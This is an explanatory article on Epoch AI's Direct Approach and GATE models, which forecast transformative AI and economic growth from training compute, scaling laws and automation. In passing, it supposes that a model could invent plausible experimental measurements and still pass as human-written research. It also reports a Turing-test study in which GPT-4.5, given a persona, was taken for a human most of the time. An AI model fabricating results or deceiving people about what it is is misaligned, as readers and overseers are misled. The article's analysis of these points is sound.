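# Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE: two compute-based models of when transformative AI arrives

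## What are the two models, and what ideas do they share?

The Direct Approach and GATE are two quantitative models of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. Both come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and both start from how much computing power AI developers use, what it costs, and what it lets an AI system do. The Direct Approach (2023) gives a probability distribution over the year transformative AI arrives. GATE (2025) projects automation, investment and economic growth over the coming decades, under assumptions the user chooses.

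Transformative AI means AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As the research group Convergence Analysis points out in *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a system could meet this definition in a laboratory, before it was adopted widely enough to transform anything.

### Who built them

In February 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set out the Direct Approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. (An autoregressive model produces a sequence piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it.) The paper mostly concerns how much computing it would take to train a language model whose long outputs a skilled reader could not reliably tell from human work. Turning that amount into a date also requires projections of spending, chips and algorithms. Epoch AI added these in an interactive version later that year,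 warning that the output did not represent the authors' all-things-considered views.

Epoch AI's researchers then turned to economics. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, July 2023) reviewed the arguments for and against the idea that AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold. The case for it rests largely on how much faster an AI workforce can expand than a human one.

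GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) followed in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates quantities that the Direct Approach takes from past trends, above all how much the world spends on AI. According to the credits in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), Ege Erdil started the project and built the prototype, Andrei Potlogea refined the economics and Besiroglu coordinated. The other core contributors were Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Barnett, so both creators of the Direct Approach also worked on GATE. GATE also came with a warning. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises users to treat the results as a qualitative description of some key dynamics and not as precise predictions.

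Less than four weeks later, on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced a startup that aims to fully automate the economy (*Mechanize, Inc*, 2025). Barnett had already left Epoch AI by then, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to leave about a month later (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, 2025).

### Tokens, FLOP and effective compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI puts a typical scientific paper at 8.4 pages of 500 words, which is 4,200 words or about 5,600 tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training runs the model over a great deal of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions.

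This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Learning from one token takes about six operations per parameter, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. A toy model with 1,000 parameters therefore needs about 2,000 FLOP to produce a token, and about 6 × 1,000 × 20,000, or 120 million, FLOP to train on 20,000 tokens.

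When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Erdil and colleagues estimate that an H100, then Nvidia's leading chip for AI training, costs about $30,000 and can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At full speed, 1,000 of these chips would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model is a one-off cost. The developer can then copy the parameters freely and run as many instances as the available chips allow, paying only to run them. In economic terms, training resembles research, whose results anyone can reuse, while running a model resembles paying wages. The distinction matters in GATE because a given stock of chips can be used either to train a better model or to run more copies of the current one. It hardly matters in the Direct Approach, which covers only training.

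Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Erdil and colleagues conclude from several studies of image and language models that better algorithms roughly halve the computing needed for a given result every year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the computing work by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency doubles yearly, 10 FLOP performed three years after the base year count as 80 effective FLOP. The Direct Approach counts from 2023 and GATE from the start of 2025, so the same requirement, such as 10³⁰ effective FLOP, is more demanding in GATE.

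Effective compute is a crude measure, as its users admit, because it combines different kinds of improvement into one number. An improvement might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a huge one. Some techniques greatly reduce the compute needed to match the best existing models but do little to extend what the best models can do.

The remaining piece is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted the law that the Direct Approach uses, as Convergence Analysis recounts in *Now THIS is forecasting*. Under this law, loss is the sum of a floor that no model can get below, a part that shrinks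 as the number of parameters grows, and a part that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The two shrinking parts together are the reducible loss. On the central values that Epoch AI adopted, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter part by about a fifth, and halving that part takes nearly eight times as many parameters, so each further reduction in loss requires a larger increase in scale.

### The reasoning in three steps

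In both models, an AI system's capability rises with the effective compute behind it, and some level of effective compute is enough for transformative AI. Spending, chips and algorithms determine when developers reach that level.

The case for linking compute to capability is largely historical. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that training systems such as AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980, and that simple methods repeatedly began to work once computing became cheap enough. The argument for treating compute, rather than data, as the bottleneck is that parameters and data grow at about the same rate when developers divide a compute budget well. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times the data. This argument seems fair for text, but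 it is weaker for robotics, where data are scarce and what a machine learns in simulation may carry over poorly to the real world. GATE does not model the availability of data.

A model that predicts tokens well may also still be unable to do a job. To connect the two abilities, Epoch AI relies on a 2023 study by its researcher David Owen, who found that average scores across broad sets of test tasks rise fairly smoothly with scale, even though particular skills can appear suddenly. This finding helps if the economy resembles a broad average of tasks. That is plausible, but the tests cover only a small part of what people do at work.

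The claim that some level of compute suffices seems the most contestable of the three. The Direct Approach sets a single threshold, the training requirement, and counts any model trained with more effective compute than this as transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu regard their figure as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to achieve high-quality reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people. In GATE, tasks become automatable one after another as effective compute grows, until none remain. Both models assume sufficiency, and Epoch AI says explicitly that GATE assumes any task ultimately becomes automatable given enough compute and innovation. Someone who believes that more compute and better algorithms will never produce a necessary ability, such as learning a job over many months, has a reason to reject both models, whatever their parameter values.

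Effective compute is the number of dollars spent on a training run, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For 2023, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run cost $61 million and that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If spending then rises tenfold, a dollar buys three times as much computing and algorithms become four times as efficient, effective compute rises 120-fold, to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Direct Approach repeats this projection many times, drawing the growth rates and the training requirement at random from ranges that Epoch AI considers plausible. Its probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of projections in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

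GATE uses the same three ingredients, but a single imagined decision-maker, called a social planner, sets spending. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips and research, to maximise people's lifetime welfare. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute. The Direct Approach leaves out this feedback loop, and its spending grows at roughly the historical rate until it nears a ceiling, set as a share of gross world product (the world economy's total yearly output). Epoch AI noted in 2023 that purely extrapolative models like this can overstate the likelihood of especially long timelines.

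### Two predecessors

Forecasting AI from computing power is an old idea. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the usual pace of improvement in chips, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, around 2016. Erdil and colleagues call the prediction remarkably accurate, though one success is weak evidence that the method works in general.

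Ajeya Cotra developed the modern version in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing went into "training" it. That question has no single sensible answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. The table gives their medians and weights from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. The medians assume 2020 algorithms and include Cotra's own adjustments.

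| Anchor | Training takes as much computing as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network with brain-like processing power needs, if feedback comes within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
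| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | a network with brain-like processing power needs, if it has one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The "horizon" in the table is how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For the neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied the FLOP per second of experience (about 10¹⁶) by the seconds in a horizon and by the number of horizons needed. She thought the horizon could be anywhere from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Because the result is proportional to the horizon, it is at least as uncertain.

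After estimating how much compute would be required, Cotra projected when a developer could afford it, using trends in algorithms, computing prices and willingness to spend. The Direct Approach keeps this projection almost intact but estimates the requirement differently. It is called "direct" because, as Convergence Analysis explains, it extrapolates from the measured performance of AI models, whereas Cotra's anchors rely on an analogy with brains.

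Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the other predecessor, a 2023 model of AI "takeoff", meaning the passage from AI that can do some human work to AI that can do all of it. Davidson took the compute needed for full automation as an input and focused on modeling the path to it. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a rising share of tasks. This attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. GATE uses the same link between compute and the share of tasks automated. Erdil and colleagues also follow Davidson in estimating the maximum efficiency of chips and how much progress past spending on chip research has produced.

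### Why Barnett and Besiroglu wanted something testable

Barnett and Besiroglu made two criticisms of biological anchors. The first is that Cotra's six anchors together produce a distribution over the compute requirement that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so wide that almost any date remains possible. The second, which seems more serious, is that models of this type tend to forecast human-level AI but not the weaker systems that come before it, so forecasters cannot test such a model against past data and correct its errors.

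A method built on scaling laws can, in principle, be applied to any task where a machine produces a sequence of outputs, including tasks that machines have already mastered. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing it on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by calculating how much compute the method implies for human-level play and comparing that with the compute actually needed. They also proposed timing how quickly trained people can tell machine-written text from human text. This would help estimate k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge must read to tell a model's output reliably from a human expert's. They expected experiments to narrow the uncertainty by several orders of magnitude. When they published, they had not yet tested the method empirically, so for the unmeasured quantities they averaged estimates from colleagues at Epoch AI.

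## How does the Direct Approach turn a language model's error into a compute requirement?

The worse a language model predicts human text, the less of its writing a reader needs to tell it from a person's. The Direct Approach quantifies this relationship, sets the length of text that the model must be able to write without being detected, and uses a scaling law to calculate the training compute needed.

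### From prediction error to evidence

The loss of a language model is what information theory calls cross-entropy. For each token of human text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute minus its logarithm. Cross-entropy is the average of these values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token the model thought 50% likely costs it 0.69 nats, and a token it thought 1% likely costs 4.6. Even a perfect predictor would score above zero, because people do not choose their words predictably. So the loss has two parts:

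cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence

Entropy is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities exactly match how likely people are to write each token. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities.

The scaling law in Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has a similar form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

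Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E, the floor, as the entropy of natural text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore interpret it as the KL divergence per token between the model and human writers.

KL divergence also measures how fast a judge gathers evidence. Imagine a judge who starts at even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text, and who knows the probabilities of both. If a person would write "cat" at some point with probability 2% and the model with probability 1%, seeing "cat" doubles the odds on a person, which is 0.69 nats of evidence. Some tokens point the wrong way, but on average each one adds evidence for the true author equal to the KL divergence. (The average differs slightly depending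 on who the true author is. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, treats the two averages as equal when the model is close to human.)

When should the judge stop reading? In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, the judge picks a confidence level γ and reads until the odds on one side reach γ/(1−γ). For 90% confidence that means 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats. Nine times out of ten the judge stops at 2.2 nats in favour of the truth, and one time out of ten at 2.2 nats against it, so the average is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average length of text needed:

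tokens needed ≈ (2γ − 1) × log(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL divergence

No real reader knows these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than the ideal judge. A slowdown of 50 is equivalent, on average, to noticing one piece of evidence in 50. The model's k-performance is the ideal judge's token count multiplied by the slowdown factor. In their chess example, where each move is a sample, a program with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster would be very hard to tell from the grandmaster, since few games last 250 moves.

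### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These give a parameter term of 0.08 nats and a data term of 0.16, for a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge at 90% confidence needs about 7 tokens to identify Chinchilla. A judge 50 times slower needs about 360 tokens, or 270 words.

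The same calculation, run backwards, gives the compute requirement for a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens. For the human judge to need the whole paper, the ideal judge must need 112 tokens, so the reducible loss must fall to 1.76/112, or about 0.016 nats. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and the combination that reaches this loss with the least compute is roughly 10¹⁴ parameters (N) and 5 × 10¹⁶ tokens (D). The total is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is about 50 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and the training data is about 37,000 times as large.

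The compute requirement rises very steeply with how long a model must go undetected by the judge. Under this law, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.154, so going undetected for twice as long takes about 90 times the compute. (Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship as linear, but they plot it on logarithmic axes.) The requirement is just as sensitive to the slowdown factor. If the judge is 10 times slower than ideal instead of 50 times, the requirement rises about 36,000-fold, to around 10³⁶ FLOP.

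Epoch AI's page for the interactive model gives A as 306. This looks like a misprint for 406, the value Convergence Analysis lists for the original law in its run of Epoch AI's notebook. Using 306 would cut the compute requirement by a little more than half, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### From one paper to a distribution

Epoch AI chose scientific papers because it considers producing research indistinguishable from the real thing a strong candidate for a transformative task. It then polled its staff on the two inputs it had not measured, the k-performance required and the slowdown factor. The 80% interval for the k-performance required was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The slowdown factor had a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Combining the median slowdown with the geometric midpoint of the token range, about 21,000 tokens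 or nearly four papers, gives a training requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP.

The relationship is also steep enough to magnify uncertainty in the inputs. If the two inputs vary independently, the 80% interval for the compute requirement spans about 18 orders of magnitude, even if the scaling law is exactly right. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised biological anchors for a spread of more than 20 orders of magnitude, so their own method was initially not much more precise as a forecast.

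One of Epoch AI's two adjustments dealt with requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP. The raw distribution gave these some probability, although developers had already reached that scale without producing transformative AI. Epoch AI assumed that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run, and updated on its absence during eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. This lowers the probability of values near 10²⁵ gradually. Deleting only the values below 10²⁵ would have ignored the fact that a failure at 10²⁵ is also evidence against 2 × 10²⁵.

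Epoch AI made the other adjustment because imitation gives a soft upper bound. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². It judged the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models of this kind remained dominant. The choice of 5/7 seems to be a judgment call.

Barnett's own distribution, after a similar reduction, was centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. When he introduced the method, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that it would end up useless for forecasting transformative AI. He also suggested that anyone without a view on the slowdown factor could choose one by judging over what length of text Chinchilla reasons coherently. Someone who thinks it manages a tweet but not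 a short blog post would choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50.

### Does passing for human require competence?

Barnett and Besiroglu's fundamental assumption is that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from a human's. If a model's papers were worse than human papers in some respect, a judge could use that defect to tell them apart, so if no judge can, the defect doesn't exist. They point out that the converse is false, since a program can be very good at Go and play nothing like a person.

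This argument works for an ideal judge, but the Direct Approach bases its compute requirement on a human one. In the worked example, a 5,600-token paper gives an ideal judge about 88 nats of evidence, or odds of roughly 10³⁸ to 1 that a machine wrote it. The model passes only because the human misses 98% of that evidence. We can still infer that the model is competent if the human misses only slightly odd word frequencies, but not if the missed evidence includes a subtle error in a proof. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, so an expert could check the proof. But a judge that careful would have a slowdown factor lower than the example's 50, which would make the compute requirement far higher.

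Research also involves devising experiments and collecting data, as Barnett acknowledged. He argued that high-quality, non-fraudulent papers presumably come from a process that includes those steps. That seems right, but a reader cannot always check whether the experiments were done, so a model that invented plausible measurements could pass every test based on reading alone.

A commenter raised a different worry, that important new papers go beyond all previous ones, so a model that matches the existing literature might only rehash it. Barnett called this a good point and replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote poems that were not in its training data. New poems are some evidence that a model does more than copy, but they don't show that it could discover new physics.

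Measuring performance on tasks directly would avoid having to infer it from loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. This may be a better guide to particular skills, but someone would still have to decide what benchmark score counts as transformative.

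### Is the floor the entropy of human text?

The same commenter argued that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit. Barnett agreed, but said that E should equal the entropy of language if the range of possible models is wide enough. He conceded that the models used to fit the law would probably not reach that entropy, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of preceding text.

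Later evidence suggests this limit matters. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many texts the next character keeps getting more predictable as the context grows, up to at least 10,000 characters. Other estimates of entropy do not settle the value of E. Liu converts the Chinchilla floor to 0.54 bits per character, while most estimates from compression and guessing games are around 0.8. Most of those are upper bounds, so the true value could be lower.

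The derivation needs a far more precise estimate of the entropy of English than anyone has. In the worked example, the whole permitted KL divergence is 0.016 nats per token. If the true entropy is 0.016 nats or more below E, no amount of compute brings the model close enough to human text. If the true entropy is above E, the task is easier than the formula implies.

### How far does the scaling law stretch?

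Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments at fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The worked example extrapolates ten orders of magnitude beyond that. Barnett and Besiroglu support this extrapolation by pointing out that similar power laws have held over many orders of magnitude and for several kinds of data.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) tested the extrapolation on the original data. Li and Maddison fitted the law to the smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with 50 times more compute. The law described the full dataset well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions for the larger runs were noticeably worse, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew. Li and Maddison's own formula did better in experiments with gaps of up to 1,000-fold. Barnett held that any better law can replace this one, which is fair,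 but even a 1,000-fold gap covers only three of the extrapolation's ten orders of magnitude.

The fitted constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the law again. They found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. They also found that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse. The table shows how the new fit changes the worked example.

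| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Compute for a 5,600-token paper, slowdown 50 | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Extra compute to double the length | about 90 times | about 50 times |

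The requirement falls by a factor of more than 100. Convergence Analysis found a similar effect on the full distribution when it put the new constants into Epoch AI's notebook, with the median requirement dropping from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) did confirm the original paper's practical advice to increase parameters and data at about the same rate, but the Direct Approach also depends on the loss values.

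It also depends on web text being a good proxy for scientific text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a standard scaling law applies only to the kind of data that produced it, but also reports power-law relationships between losses on different datasets, which might make it possible to convert one loss to another. A second commenter pointed out that once developers have used all the scientific papers they can get, adding other text might keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. Barnett accepted that the method needs scaling data from higher-quality text. Epoch AI said it had accounted for the mismatch in its estimates.

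### How quickly do people spot a machine?

In Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed timing experiment, volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right as often as they claimed. Comparing them with the ideal judge would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the experiment with different texts would show whether the factor is constant, as the method assumes. Liu noted that, in practice, nobody can calculate the exact probability that a human would write a given phrase. He suggested having people tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known.

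Liu also made an estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which Liu converts to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. If the bots were all like GPT-4 and followed the Chinchilla law, an ideal judge would have gathered 0.14 nats per token. The slowdown factor would then be between 5 and 14, well below Epoch AI's median of 53. This suggests a much higher compute requirement, though the estimate is shaky because the game used several different models and chat is not web text.

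*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a stricter test. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had 8 messages. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. When it was given only minimal instructions, they picked it 36% of the time.

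A slowdown factor cannot describe the first of these results, because the judges moved away from the truth rather than slowly towards it. The difference between 73% and 36% also came entirely from the instructions, so a model's training loss does not determine how long it can fool people. Judges did best when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, which an observer who can only read a finished text cannot do.

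The test also shows that passing for human can be very different from being competent. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a person. Jones and Bergen conclude that they measured humanlikeness and did not directly measure intelligence. Five minutes of small talk is much easier to fake than a scientific paper, and their judges were not experts looking for mistakes, so the result does not refute the premise for long technical work.

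### Progress that does not come from imitation

Liu estimated that, with a slowdown of 10 and the technology of the time, training a model to write a convincing paper would cost about 200 years of world output. He concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be just a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture. In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's forecasts wrote that imitating people seemed a very inefficient way to train powerful AI, and that about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 seemed a reasonable guess for the requirement.

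One alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Models can also use more computation to reason before they answer, and the Direct Approach does not count that computation.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians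 had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so Claude had no human proof of it to imitate. As first released, the proof ran to 17 million lines, and a judge would suspect a machine after reading a small part of it. It would therefore do badly by the standard of k-performance, even though it settled the question.

This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which never required a competent system to look human. But it makes the upper bound less useful. The 5/7 adjustment assumes that the bound is too high by a few orders of magnitude, and we can't use the scaling law for loss to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning or longer reasoning might save. Mathematics may be an especially favourable case, since a computer can check every step of a proof. Where checking an answer requires a slow experiment, there is less feedback to train on, and imitating skilled people may remain more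 important.

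## How does GATE turn investment in compute into automation and growth?

GATE's feedback loop starts with the world economy's output, which is $110 trillion in the first simulated year, 2025. The social planner can spend each dollar on consumption, on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, or on AI, through chips, hardware research or software research.

The *GATE* paper gives conflicting values for some defaults. For example, it lists the maximum possible gain in software efficiency as 10,000-fold in a table but 100,000-fold in the accompanying text. Epoch AI's documentation for the interactive version gives a single set of defaults, including the 10,000-fold figure, and is the better guide to what the simulation uses.

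### Buying chips

At first, a dollar buys chips that can perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. The price rises steeply if the planner buys quickly, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and the industry relies on specialised equipment that is hard to make in larger numbers. With the default values, the bill for a year's purchases is

bill = V × ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8

Here V is what the existing stock of chips would cost at the ordinary price, and x is the year's purchases as a fraction of that stock. Buying chips equal to 10% of the stock costs 1.3 times the ordinary price, and buying chips equal to 100% costs ten times. For ordinary capital, buying 100% costs only 1.5 times the ordinary price. The fourth power seems to be a judgment call, since Epoch AI just wanted a penalty much steeper than the usual quadratic one.

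In GATE, chips also wear out at 30% a year, a rate Epoch AI took from failures in the Titan supercomputer. The penalty applies to replacements too, so the planner pays 2.3 times the ordinary price to keep the stock of chips constant.

### Buying research

A dollar of research makes either chips or algorithms more efficient. Better hardware affects only the chips that the planner buys afterwards, while better software improves every chip already running. Both kinds of progress follow the same rule:

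growth rate of efficiency = constant × (spending)^λ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × brake

The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. The exponent φ makes each further gain harder than the last. The brake falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. Software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year, doubling about every 16 months. Epoch AI chose a slower rate than most studies of algorithms report because it expects progress towards automating every task to be slower than on particular benchmarks.

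Suppose software has become 100 times as efficient. That is halfway to its ceiling in orders of magnitude, so the brake halves growth. The documented defaults imply a φ of about 0.11 for software, which cuts growth by a further 40%. If spending has stayed the same, growth is now 21% a year. Restoring it to 70% through spending alone would take about $28 trillion a year, 5,600 times the original $5 billion. The paper instead gives φ as 0.32, which would leave growth at 8%. The difference matters because Epoch AI lists the returns to research among the parameters that affect results most.

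### Training models and running them

The planner divides each year's effective compute between training and running models. GATE treats all training as one continuous run, which somewhat overstates the size of the largest model because it pools the work of rival laboratories. Including earlier training adds relatively little to the total, since compute grows exponentially.

Using more compute to run a model can partly make up for less training. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. By default, GATE treats 100 times more running compute on a task as equivalent to 10 times more training compute. It caps this tradeoff at 100,000 times more running compute, which is equivalent to about 316 times more training compute. GATE therefore multiplies the largest training run by 316 when it calculates automation.

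### From compute to automated tasks

Erdil and colleagues rank the economy's tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. AI can do the first 10% at the start, and that share stays constant until compute (including the factor of 316) reaches a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and reaches 100% at the training requirement, which is 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default.

The FLOP gap determines the threshold. Epoch AI sets it as a fraction, 0.55, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the training requirement. That run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10^25.7, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the gap is 5.9. Automation therefore starts to increase at 10^30.6 FLOP. Between the threshold and the requirement, with C as the compute,

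automated share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

| Tasks AI can do | Compute, including the factor of 316 (effective FLOP) | Largest training run (effective FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (threshold) | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 |
| 90% | 10^35.8 | 10^33.3 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 |

Each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for the gap is weak. It reasoned that AI might begin to automate much more of the economy after about another decade of compute growth. It allows gap fractions from 0.4 to 0.8, and at 0.8, compute is already past the threshold when the simulation begins.

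GATE's training requirement comes from Cotra's biological anchors, not the Direct Approach. It is a rough central estimate, more than four orders of magnitude above the 10³² FLOP on which Barnett centred his own distribution. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, since GATE's requirement is for AI that can do every task.

The units also seem mismatched. Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute from the start of 2025. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year from 2020 to 2025, 10^36.5 FLOP in Cotra's units would be about 10^35 in GATE's. The paper includes no such conversion. If Epoch AI didn't convert the figure, GATE's default puts automation later than Cotra's estimate implies.

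### Digital workers and bottlenecks

The planner must also pay to run the AI on the tasks it can automate. A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task, a figure derived from early software for reading printed characters, and 10²⁴ on the hardest, somewhat above an estimate of what the human brain performs. At 2025 chip prices and software efficiency, the chips for one digital worker cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task, about $30 for one in the middle and $1 million for the hardest. Running the AI on tasks beyond its training takes more compute, for example 100 times the usual amount for a task that needs ten times as much training.

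Human and digital workers on the same task simply add up. GATE then combines all the tasks into a single quantity, the labour composite, and combines that with capital:

labour composite = (average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

output = constant × (labour composite)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

The paper uses T for both the labour composite and the training requirement, which are unrelated. The substitution parameter ρ is −0.65 by default. A negative value means that tasks complement one another, so a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited record-keeping still needs nurses.

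In a simple example, people start out spread evenly across all tasks, and AI then takes over a third of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost. A very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. If the displaced workers stay idle, the labour composite rises by a factor of (2/3)^(−1/0.65), or 1.87. If they move to the other tasks, each of those has 1.5 times as many people and the composite rises 2.8-fold. With capital fixed, output then rises by a factor of 2.8^0.65, or 1.95, so it doesn't quite double even though labour on a third of all tasks is free and unlimited.

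Most of the rise in this limit comes when few tasks remain. With half of all tasks free, output can rise 3.1-fold; with 90% free, about 45-fold; and with 99% free, about 2,000-fold. Once AI can do every task, the size of the human workforce no longer limits production, and the planner can expand labour and capital together.

These results depend heavily on ρ. Epoch AI allows values from −5 to −0.2, and over that range the limit in the one-third example runs from 1.4 to 4.9 times the original output. The default value of ρ comes from a meta-analysis of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which isn't the same as how easily one task replaces another.

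GATE also keeps ρ constant, although the way people and AI work together will probably change during the transition. AI that does routine work can make an experienced lawyer more productive, and a later system might supervise or replace that lawyer. Erdil and colleagues accept that the real pattern is likely to be richer than the model's and to change over time. GATE overstates the bottleneck if businesses learn to reorganise around the few tasks that still need people, and understates it if those tasks become harder to do without.

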